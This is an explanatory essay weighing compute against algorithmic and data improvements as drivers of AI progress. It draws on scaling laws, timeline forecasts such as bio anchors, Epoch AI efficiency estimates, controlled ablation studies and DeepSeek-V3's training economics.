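# Is compute or algorithmic innovation the main driver of AI progress?

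## What the question asks and where the positions come from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly since the early 2010s, and researchers attribute most of the improvement to two changes. Developers now train systems with far more computing power, and they have found better methods and better data, which get more out of the same computing power. Researchers disagree about how much each change has contributed. The answer matters for forecasts, because a forecaster has to choose which trend to extrapolate, and for policy, because a government can restrict chip sales far more easily than the spread of an idea.

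### Compute, loss and efficiency

A language model is a neural network, a program whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first, general stage of training, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next piece of text. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

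*Loss* measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better. A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts loss from the size of the model, the amount of data and the compute. The best-known version comes from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that would remain at any scale, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. Training compute is roughly six times N times D, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can work out the best balance of model size and data, and predict the resulting loss, before training begins. With that balance, each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss above E by about the same proportion.

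*Algorithmic progress* is the fall over time in the training compute needed for a given performance. If last year's methods needed 30 units of compute to reach some level of performance and this year's need 10, efficiency has tripled. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A developer who uses ten times the compute with methods three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute. Researchers often measure such gains in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, because OOMs can be added together. In the example, compute contributes 1 OOM and efficiency about 0.5, so compute accounts for roughly two thirds of the total.

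Algorithmic progress, as usually measured, includes gains from better data. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, raises the possibility that data accounts for most of that progress. The essay also points to a small number of innovations that help more when developers use more compute. Where these innovations matter, growth in compute produces part of the gain that researchers record as algorithmic, so the two factors are hard to separate.

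### Three questions in one phrase

The question of what mainly drives AI progress contains at least three questions. Did compute or better methods contribute more to the gains of a given past period? Which of them limits progress now, so that having more of it would speed up a laboratory most? Could either one sustain progress if the other stopped growing? The answers can differ, because a laboratory may owe most of its past gains to compute but now be limited by a lack of good ideas.

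The answer to even the historical question depends on the level of performance chosen as the target. A commenter on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a forecasting essay by the prominent AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer chess championship, with the much later Stockfish 8. Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 title with about a fiftieth of the compute. Newer hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a thousandfold, so hardware looks like the bigger contributor. But if the target is the standard of play of 2015, software is the bigger contributor, because no practical amount of extra hardware would bring Fritz up to that standard.

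Mark Xu, another commenter, explained the reversal with a model in which every algorithm has a range where more compute improves its results, and beyond which returns fall steeply. A new algorithm may be only modestly better within the old one's range. Its larger benefit is that it keeps improving at scales where the old one has stopped. Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning submission in 2007 combined 107 models because researchers then had no standard way to get a better answer by using the same compute on one larger model.

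Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had drawn a similar lesson from the whole history of AI. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that could use ever more computation won in the end, while methods that relied on human expertise fell behind. The physicist Michael Nielsen notes in a commentary that these general methods were above all search and learning. The essay is a case for compute, but search and learning are ideas too, and their merit was that they gave researchers a way to use it.

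The researcher Carl Shulman thought that compute should have "pride of place" in forecasts. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, he pointed out that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the human labour going into AI had grown by only a few. Someone replied that algorithms can improve even when labour is constant, because a research team of fixed size keeps making discoveries. Shulman granted that if compute and labour rise in step, one cannot tell from their histories alone which mattered more. He relied instead on experiments that run old and new software on old and new hardware, and he read the results as favouring hardware. The chess result makes that reading less secure, because such experiments can only compare programs at levels of performance that both can reach.

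### Forecasting from compute

The argument sharpened when forecasters tried to use the growth of compute to predict when future AI would arrive. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, posted her *Draft report on AI timelines*, usually called the biological anchors report. She wanted to estimate when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

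Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra looked for reference points, or anchors, in biology. One anchor was the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. Another was the computation of all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. Other anchors fell between these two and were estimates of the compute needed to train a neural network comparable to the brain, with different assumptions about how far ahead the system would have to plan. According to Epoch AI's summary, she spread 90% of her probability across the anchors and assigned 10% to the possibility that all of them were far too low.

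She then projected how much compute a developer could buy, based on trends in spending and chip prices, and lowered the requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress. Transformative AI becomes affordable once a developer can buy the required compute. According to the writer Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, published in Astral Codex Ten, she put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

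Cotra based her rate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much compute successive image-recognition models needed to match AlexNet, a landmark system of 2012. The requirement fell about 44-fold in seven years, halving roughly every 16 months, so efficiency rose by nearly 70% a year. Cotra assumed only about 30% a year because she suspected that progress on a narrow test, which many researchers could work on directly, would overstate progress towards a system that nobody had yet built. Alexander reprints her reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), along with her warning that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

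Yudkowsky thought the method could not work at all. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a dialogue in which he invents his opponents' lines, he argued that AI's arrival date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power AI requires at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the supply of computing power follows a trend that anyone can graph. The requirement depends on algorithms nobody has found yet, and he argued that the human brain is no guide to it because the brain uses computation in its own way. He wrote that the method is no better than predicting that AI will arrive once computers can draw the 20 watts a brain consumes.

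His historical example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 10 trillion operations a second, by about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without producing human-level AI. But the example is weaker than it looks because, as commenters found, Moravec wrote in his book that human equivalence was about 40 years away, which would mean roughly 2028.

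A stronger argument in the essay draws out what a rate of algorithmic progress would imply. If the compute needed for a fixed task halves every two to three years, Yudkowsky calculated, then the techniques of 2006 should have been enough to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks more than a few layers deep, and they could not have learned it just by having more compute. If he was right, some of what the best algorithms contribute cannot be expressed as a multiplier on compute, which Xu's model also implies.

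Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky was wrong to think Cotra had assumed developers would reach transformative AI by scaling up the deep learning of 2020. He said she had claimed that once this brute-force route became affordable, somebody would take either that route or a cheaper one. Her estimate was therefore a soft upper bound on the date, a point Karnofsky also made in the title of a companion essay, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He also saw no reason to be confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040, since deep learning had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs.

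Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed most directly about whether the brute-force method would eventually work. If it wouldn't, the upper bound based on it is meaningless. Yudkowsky suspected that a GPT-type model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to that design, with decades of further innovation, would probably succeed.

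In February 2026 Alexander checked Cotra's forecast against what had happened since. He used a 2025 review by John Crox, which compared the assumptions in Cotra's report and in a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold a year, with training compute growing 3.6-fold and efficiency 3.0-fold. Cotra's assumptions about spending and the price of computation were close. Her large mistake was to assume algorithmic progress of 30% a year, when the measured figure was about 200%. That assumption explains roughly three quarters of the shortfall, counted in orders of magnitude. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its predicted date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) moved from 2043 to 2030.

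Astral Codex Ten attributes the error to the choice of test. Matching AlexNet was an easy task on which researchers had already made the simple improvements, and efficiency rises much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. So Yudkowsky was right about where the uncertainty lay, because the forecast appeared to be about compute but depended on a guess about algorithms. He was less right about the form progress would take. Alexander finds no paradigm shift since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect, and judges even the turn to reasoning models in 2024 too small to count. The gains from better methods have mostly looked like a multiplier on compute, but a much larger one than Cotra allowed. Her method of turning compute estimates into dates also stayed in use longer than her numbers did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) records that both Davidson's model and a later one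 from Epoch AI used the same method to set the compute that AGI would require.

### Counting the orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also used effective compute, but without the biological comparisons. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that reached a wide audience in technology and government. In the opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, he asks how much effective compute separated OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from its GPT-4 (2023), and whether the next four years would bring as large an increase.

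He estimates that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which together makes a factor of about ten. Alexander later reported a similar figure, 10.7-fold, but the agreement is weak confirmation because both men drew on Epoch AI.

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | After GPT-4 (2023–2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
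| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess 5 |
| Unhobbling | from base model to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The most reliable is the rate of algorithmic progress in image recognition, about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021, which Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated from a decade of mostly public research. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, with wider error bars. The training compute figures for GPT-2 and GPT-4 are also outside estimates by Epoch AI, and the one for GPT-4 ranges from 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a factor of five.

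The estimate of 1 to 2 OOMs of efficiency gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is Aschenbrenner's own judgment. Four years at the trend rate would give 2 OOMs, but he allows for less because GPT-3 was mainly a larger GPT-2, and because OpenAI reportedly finished pretraining GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves only about two years for new methods to accumulate. As a rough check, he compares prices. GPT-3 and GPT-4 cost about the same to use when each was released, although a much more capable model should have been larger and so more expensive to run. From this he infers that better algorithms supplied perhaps half of the gain in effective compute between the two. He calls the calculation naive. It mixes the cost of running a model with the cost of training one.

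The figures in the column for 2023 to 2027 are all projections. The headline figure is an increase of 5 OOMs, or 100,000-fold, but the underlying trends of 1 OOM a year would give only 4 OOMs, or 10,000-fold, over four years. Reaching 5 OOMs with 2 from algorithms requires 3 from compute. Aschenbrenner describes 2 OOMs of compute as very likely and 3 as only plausible, so his best guess is at the optimistic end of his own range.

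On these numbers, compute was the larger factor between GPT-2 and GPT-4, accounting for between two thirds and four fifths of the total. But the total leaves out what Aschenbrenner calls *unhobbling*, meaning changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. Developers had taught models to follow instructions by training them on human ratings of their answers, found that models solve more mathematics problems when they work step by step, and begun to connect models to web browsers and other tools. Such changes can have large effects, and often use a small fraction of the compute needed for pretraining. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that success on its agent tasks rose from 5% with the GPT-4 base model to 20% with the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with later training and tools.

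In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner separates the gains from unhobbling, such as giving a model a web browser or having it work step by step, from gains in training efficiency because the two cannot be measured on the same scale. A more efficient training method gives a better base model for the same compute, so a single multiplier describes it reasonably well. The value of unhobbling varies with the task. He estimates that working step by step can equal more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics and reasoning problems, but there is no reason to expect the same on a question that only requires recalling a fact. He still guesses that unhobbling has mattered about as much as either compute or training efficiency. If so, he concludes, algorithmic progress in the broad sense may account for more than half of all the gains, and the ranking of compute and algorithms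 depends on whether unhobbling counts as algorithmic progress.

The heads of the leading laboratories have also taken sides, though less sharply than their reputations suggest. Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he still held his 2017 view that compute, data and a few other ingredients that scale matter much more than clever techniques. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in December 2025 that developers must push scaling as far as it will go, but that AGI would probably also need one or two more breakthroughs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that the age of scaling had lasted from 2020 to 2025 and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with very large computers.

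## How much of the progress in pretraining came from each

Researchers have studied the split most closely for pretraining, because they can use loss to compare models built years apart. The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech measured how quickly the compute needed to reach a given loss had fallen since 2012.

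### Adding time to the scaling law

The team collected results for more than 400 language models, mostly from published papers, and had enough information to use 231 of them. For each of these, they knew the publication date, number of parameters, amount of training text and loss on one of three standard collections of text.

They took the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, and replaced the number of parameters N and the amount of text D with effective quantities that grow every year:

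N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the yearly rates at which better methods increase effective parameters and effective data. If a is positive, a model from 2020 performs as well as a somewhat larger model from 2015. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so a + b is the yearly growth rate of effective compute from better methods alone. The team tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted the performance of models that weren't used to fit it.

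Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 8 months, so efficiency rose about 2.8-fold a year. The uncertainty is large. The first version of their paper gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, and the version published at the NeurIPS conference gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Across the wider interval, the yearly rise in efficiency ranges from less than 50% to 64-fold.

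The team extended the central trend for methods across the years 2014 to 2023 and compared it with the growth in training compute over the same period. Compute contributed more orders of magnitude than methods did.

| | Growth, 2014–2023 | OOMs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 1,000,000-fold | 6.0 | 58% |
| Algorithmic progress | about 22,000-fold | 4.3 | 42% |
| Effective compute | about 22 billion-fold | 10.3 | 100% |

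Ho and colleagues describe compute's share as "slightly under two-thirds". A chart in the same paper shows compute growing 17-million-fold, which would raise the share to 62%.

They also divided the credit using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. For each change, they calculated how much adding it improves a model's predicted performance, averaged over every order in which the changes could be added. By this measure, larger models and more data produced 60–95% of the improvement and better algorithms 5–40%, depending on the two models compared. Algorithms account for about 24% of the improvement from a 2012 recurrent network to GPT-3, and about 7% of the improvement from an early transformer of 2018 to GPT-3. (The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the network design on which nearly all later language models are based.) The team found no sign that algorithmic progress had slowed,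 so they think its share fell because spending on compute jumped around 2018.

These results favour compute, but they rest on an extrapolation. No comparison in the data shows an efficiency gain of even 10,000-fold, let alone 22,000-fold. Developers also adopted better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically.

The economist Parker Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the formula wrongly assumes every laboratory has equally good methods in a given year. A laboratory probably decides how much data and compute to use partly based on the quality of its methods. If the laboratories with the best methods also train on the most data, the fit attributes some of the effect of methods to data and underestimates the rate of algorithmic progress. If better methods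 let laboratories use less data, the fit overestimates the rate.

Whitfill could not establish which of these happens, but found one clue. The formula calculates the rate of progress by dividing by β, the exponent on data. β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments but about 0.04 in the 2024 fit, so the rate may be about nine times too high. Correcting for that would reduce the 22,000-fold gain to roughly threefold and raise compute's share above 90%. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass, because the two values of β could differ for other reasons. Ho and colleagues had already noticed the gap and suggested that most of their models fall in a range of compute where it is hard to tell one exponent from another.

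### Gains that grow with compute

Researchers can get around the problem by running experiments in which they set the method and the compute independently. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with very small models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped one component at a time for an older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a fixed loss.

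Most individual improvements made training less than twice as efficient. A newer way of encoding the order of words made it 44% more efficient, and a newer activation function (the simple operation each artificial neuron applies to its input) made it 17% more efficient. The team also compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before 2017, which reads text one piece at a time. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, well short of the 21.7 times expected from multiplying all the separate gains. The team attributes this to old components working worse among new ones than they did in their original setting, as a Model T engine would in a modern car, which means that tests of one component at a time exaggerate its value.

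The team used estimates from other papers for improvements that were too hard to test at this size. They allowed a factor of 3 for better data, 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece. Together with the improvements they tested, these came to about 76-fold, which leaves a factor of nearly 300 between the innovations they could identify and the 22,000-fold estimate.

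Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the gap by showing that the transformer's advantage depends on scale. They trained transformers and LSTMs in a range of sizes. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach the harder target of 4.4.

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with training compute because its loss falls faster. In the fitted scaling laws, the part of the loss that training can remove is proportional to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is training compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which the LSTM's compute would have to exceed the transformer's to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives a gain that grows roughly as the LSTM's compute to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067/0.093), so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that compute.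 By contrast, refinements to the transformer since 2017 are worth about the same small factor at any scale, because old and new transformers improve with compute at almost the same rate.

The team identified one other innovation whose benefit depends on scale. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The two recommendations perform similarly at the scale of Kaplan's experiments, but the newer one's advantage grows as training runs get larger.

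The switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain when extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10²² FLOP. The Chinchilla correction gives 3.7-fold and everything else in the calculation 2.6-fold, which multiply to a total of about 3,360-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, the two scale-dependent innovations, transformers and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88% of that total.

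A measured rate of algorithmic progress can therefore include gains that come only from increasing compute. Suppose a developer adopts the transformer, and its first model is 30 times as efficient as an LSTM. If the developer then changes only the size of its training runs, the fitted curves imply that its latest model would be about 180 times as efficient after a hundredfold increase in training compute. A comparison with the LSTM would show a sixfold gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the developer had introduced no new algorithms.

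The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, growing along the historical trend in compute, would appear to become 63% more efficient every year relative to an LSTM, but would show only a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer, with no yearly gain. The 2024 formula cannot distinguish efficiency that rises with compute from efficiency that rises with time, because it models efficiency as a function of time and compute has also grown fairly steadily over time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding as conclusive evidence against treating efficiency as a simple multiplier on compute.

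The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. The largest models in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the team extended the trends across about four orders of magnitude of compute to reach 2023 levels, so a small error in the exponents becomes a large error in the total. When the team changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, a range that includes the 22,000-fold estimate. In an abstract presented at the 2026 ICML conference, Gundlach and colleagues put the total at 6,930-fold, about twice the latest figure. The LSTMs may also have done worse than they could have, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs. The scale-dependent share was more robust than the total, and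 remained above half in these tests.

### Better data or better model design

We can't learn much about the effect of better data from either of these studies. In the 2024 fit, gains from a better dataset are included in algorithmic progress, and the later experiments used one dataset throughout. In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published an experiment designed to separate the effect of better data from that of better algorithms.

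For each year from 2019 to 2025, Dwarkesh Patel and Han chose a published recipe for building and training a model, and a public dataset. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, whose creators trained a classifier to pick out the web text most likely to improve a model. They then trained old recipes on new data and new recipes on old data, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the results using scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss depends on the text and so could not be compared.

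At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of improvement in data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and improvement in recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. Combining the newest recipe with the newest data raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in total. That total is well below the 44-fold gain expected if the separate gains multiplied, and the annual rate is well below the roughly threefold rate in the 2024 study.

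A 12-fold gain from data would more than cover the difference between the 3,360-fold and 22,000-fold totals, though the periods and performance measures differ. It is also much larger than the factor of 3 that Gundlach and colleagues allowed for data.

Dwarkesh Patel and Han argue that work on model design mattered mainly because it made large training runs possible, by preventing instability and getting around limits on memory and speed. Comparisons between small models miss nearly all of that benefit. The benefit of higher-quality data may also shrink with scale, because a large model has more capacity to spare for poor text than a small one. Strict filtering may leave a large model with so little text that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times.

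The results also depend on the choice of tests. The Pile, a dataset that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the much smaller OpenWebText, probably because little of that material helps with general multiple-choice questions in English. A programming test might have ranked the datasets differently. Most of the datasets are also selections from the same collection of web pages, so the experiment leaves out synthetic data (text generated by other models) and text written by paid experts.

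### The frontier and the models behind it

The experiments above used models far smaller than any commercial system. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including some of the largest. They fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning, from its training compute, release period and developer. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2.

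Compute accounted for 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude, compute made up about 81% of the combined gain, compared with 58% in the 2024 study.

Across all 809 models, compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Models from the same company could differ more than 40-fold in efficiency, and some developers consistently got better results than others from the same amount of compute. Efficiency mattered most for small models. The compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold among the major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when smaller developers are included. So building the best model in the world depended mainly on compute, while matching an older model cheaply depended much more on methods and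 data.

The frontier figure probably overstates compute's role. Mertens and colleagues start their comparison from Meta's Llama 2 70B, which used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. OpenAI had already released GPT-4, which Epoch AI estimates used at least ten times as much, so compute at the true frontier grew by much less than 5,000-fold. The training compute of the end point, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, is uncertain because OpenAI has not published it and the team relied on an outside estimate. When they removed all the models with estimates from that source, compute was still the largest factor at the frontier.

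Scale dependence also affects this result. Nearly all the models in the sample are transformers, so the formula attributes the whole benefit of scaling up to compute, including the part that exists only because transformers use large amounts of compute so well. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before they answer. When the team added the ten it had data for, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but remained the largest factor.

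### Revising the yearly rate

In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, gave a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability now falls about 10-fold a year. He put an 80% chance on the true figure being between 2-fold and 50-fold. His new estimate is much higher than the roughly 3-fold a year in his earlier work, partly because it covers post-training as well as pretraining, and partly because later studies of how quickly developers catch up with existing models had produced higher figures.

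Ho had little confidence in the number. He called Whitfill's criticism of his own paper potentially devastating, and pointed out that developers can tune models to do better on benchmarks without the models improving as much at real work. He also found the implications hard to believe. A rate of 10-fold a year would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Their designs do not look different enough to account for that.

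He offered two explanations, better data and scale dependence, but was not sure that even both together were enough. Part of the gain from data may come from the way researchers count compute. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97% of the performance of the original BERT model with about 3% of the training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, whose outputs DistilBERT needed, so the saving looks like a large improvement in efficiency.

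Scale dependence can explain measured gains only while training runs keep growing, but Ho observed that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data was the more likely cause.

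## What DeepSeek and reasoning models show

In December 2024 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that came close to the best American models on many tests. DeepSeek estimated that the training run cost about $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model based on V3. Shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell about 17%, and many people concluded that ingenuity had replaced compute. DeepSeek published enough about V3 to show where the savings came from and roughly how large they were.

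### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of its network is divided into separate blocks called experts. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model scores every expert and uses only the eight with the highest scores, along with a few shared parts of the network that process every token. As a result, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

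This design works badly if the same few experts get most of the tokens, because the chips that hold the others then sit idle. Developers had usually prevented this by penalising uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler method, slightly lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones after each training step.

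Only the active parameters count towards training compute, because the others do no arithmetic. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula gives:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its training compute as 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 to 12 times V3's. The same formula implies that Llama's training text was only about 6% longer than V3's, so nearly all of the difference in compute comes from the number of active parameters. DeepSeek still reported better results for V3 than for any other open model.

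DeepSeek also sped up training by doing most of the multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the more common 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles their speed. Numbers this coarse can introduce errors, so DeepSeek scaled them in small groups to keep one unusually large value from reducing the precision of all the rest. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the network at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of what 16-bit training achieved. Studies that measure algorithmic progress in FLOP don't capture this speedup, because V3 performed the same number of operations in less time.

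The cost figure is 2.788 million hours of chip time multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The technical report states that the total leaves out earlier research and test runs. The total also leaves out salaries. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 of the hours, or about $10,000. During that stage, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in the R1 series, and the total doesn't include the cost of producing that model.

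### Ahead of the trend or on it

Dario Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) argued that V3's cost was about what existing trends predicted. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about 4-fold a year. V3 resembled American models from roughly a year earlier, so by his estimate it should have cost about a quarter as much. He also thought V3 was enough worse than those models to halve the expected cost again, so an eightfold saving would be normal. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training one of those models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $20 million to $50 million, V3 cost about 4 to 9 times less, which fits his argument.

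The difference in compute between the model and Llama, however, is far larger than five months of progress would explain. At 4-fold a year, that progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8. But Meta had kept to a standard design and attributed Llama 3's gains mainly to better data and larger scale, so Llama is a poor guide to what the most efficient laboratories could do in 2024.

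Amodei's comparison has weaknesses too. His 4-fold rate includes both better hardware and better methods, and readers cannot check what Anthropic spent. He also runs a competitor of DeepSeek and was defending chip export controls, which a cheap Chinese model seemed to undermine. Still, he called V3's engineering innovations genuine and impressive, and said that every leading laboratory regularly finds improvements of this kind, most of them worth about 1.2-fold, some 2-fold and a very few 10-fold. On this view, V3 can be a real advance and still be on trend, because such advances make up the trend.

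He also argued that cheaper training would not reduce demand for chips, because when an innovation halves the cost of a given level of performance, companies spend at least as much as before and train a better model.

### The chips behind the efficiency

Dylan Patel, who heads the research firm SemiAnalysis, made a similar case with more detail about hardware in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The paper compared the $6 million figure to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as its full cost. It estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, shared about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, and that their servers cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to operate. V3's training run used 2,048 chips, about 4% of that fleet. The two companies used the rest for trading, serving customers and research, including the months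 of experiments that produced the memory-saving technique V3 uses when it generates text.

These are outside estimates, and Amodei's essay does not independently confirm them because it relies on the same chip count. SemiAnalysis sells research to the industry, including the data behind this estimate, so it has a commercial interest in the subject and most readers cannot check its calculations.

Dylan Patel argues more broadly that efficiency and compute work together, and that frontier companies use every efficiency gain to get more out of larger chip purchases. *DeepSeek Debates* reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3 had fallen 1,200-fold, while laboratories' total spending kept rising. For example, SemiAnalysis' *AI Value Capture* (2026) reports that software alone raised the output of one Nvidia chip running R1 about 14-fold, and that the best current hardware produced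 about 17 times as much as the best setup of the older H100, or 32 times with even lower-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes versions of the software techniques involved, so DeepSeek's ideas have made the newest American chips more productive.

This is good evidence that better methods have not reduced the demand for compute. It is weaker evidence that compute contributes more to progress, because rising spending reflects the gains companies expect from chips rather than the gains they have already made.

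DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has since described compute as his company's main constraint. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors in 2026, according to meeting minutes quoted by Zhang in the news service Yicai (*DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reported that he put China 6 to 18 months behind, mainly because it lacks computing power, not talent. The Taiwanese outlet TechNews also reported that DeepSeek's available compute could support only models on the order of ten billion parameters (*DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力*, 2026). He presumably meant active parameters, since V3 already had 671 billion in total.

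The remarks became public through a leaked document, and *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) describes them only as widely attributed to Liang. A founder raising money also has a reason to say he lacks money and chips. But DeepSeek's behaviour fits the remarks. In May 2026 it completed its first outside funding round, worth 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion), and Liang supplied 40% of it himself, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. He also told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering them as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

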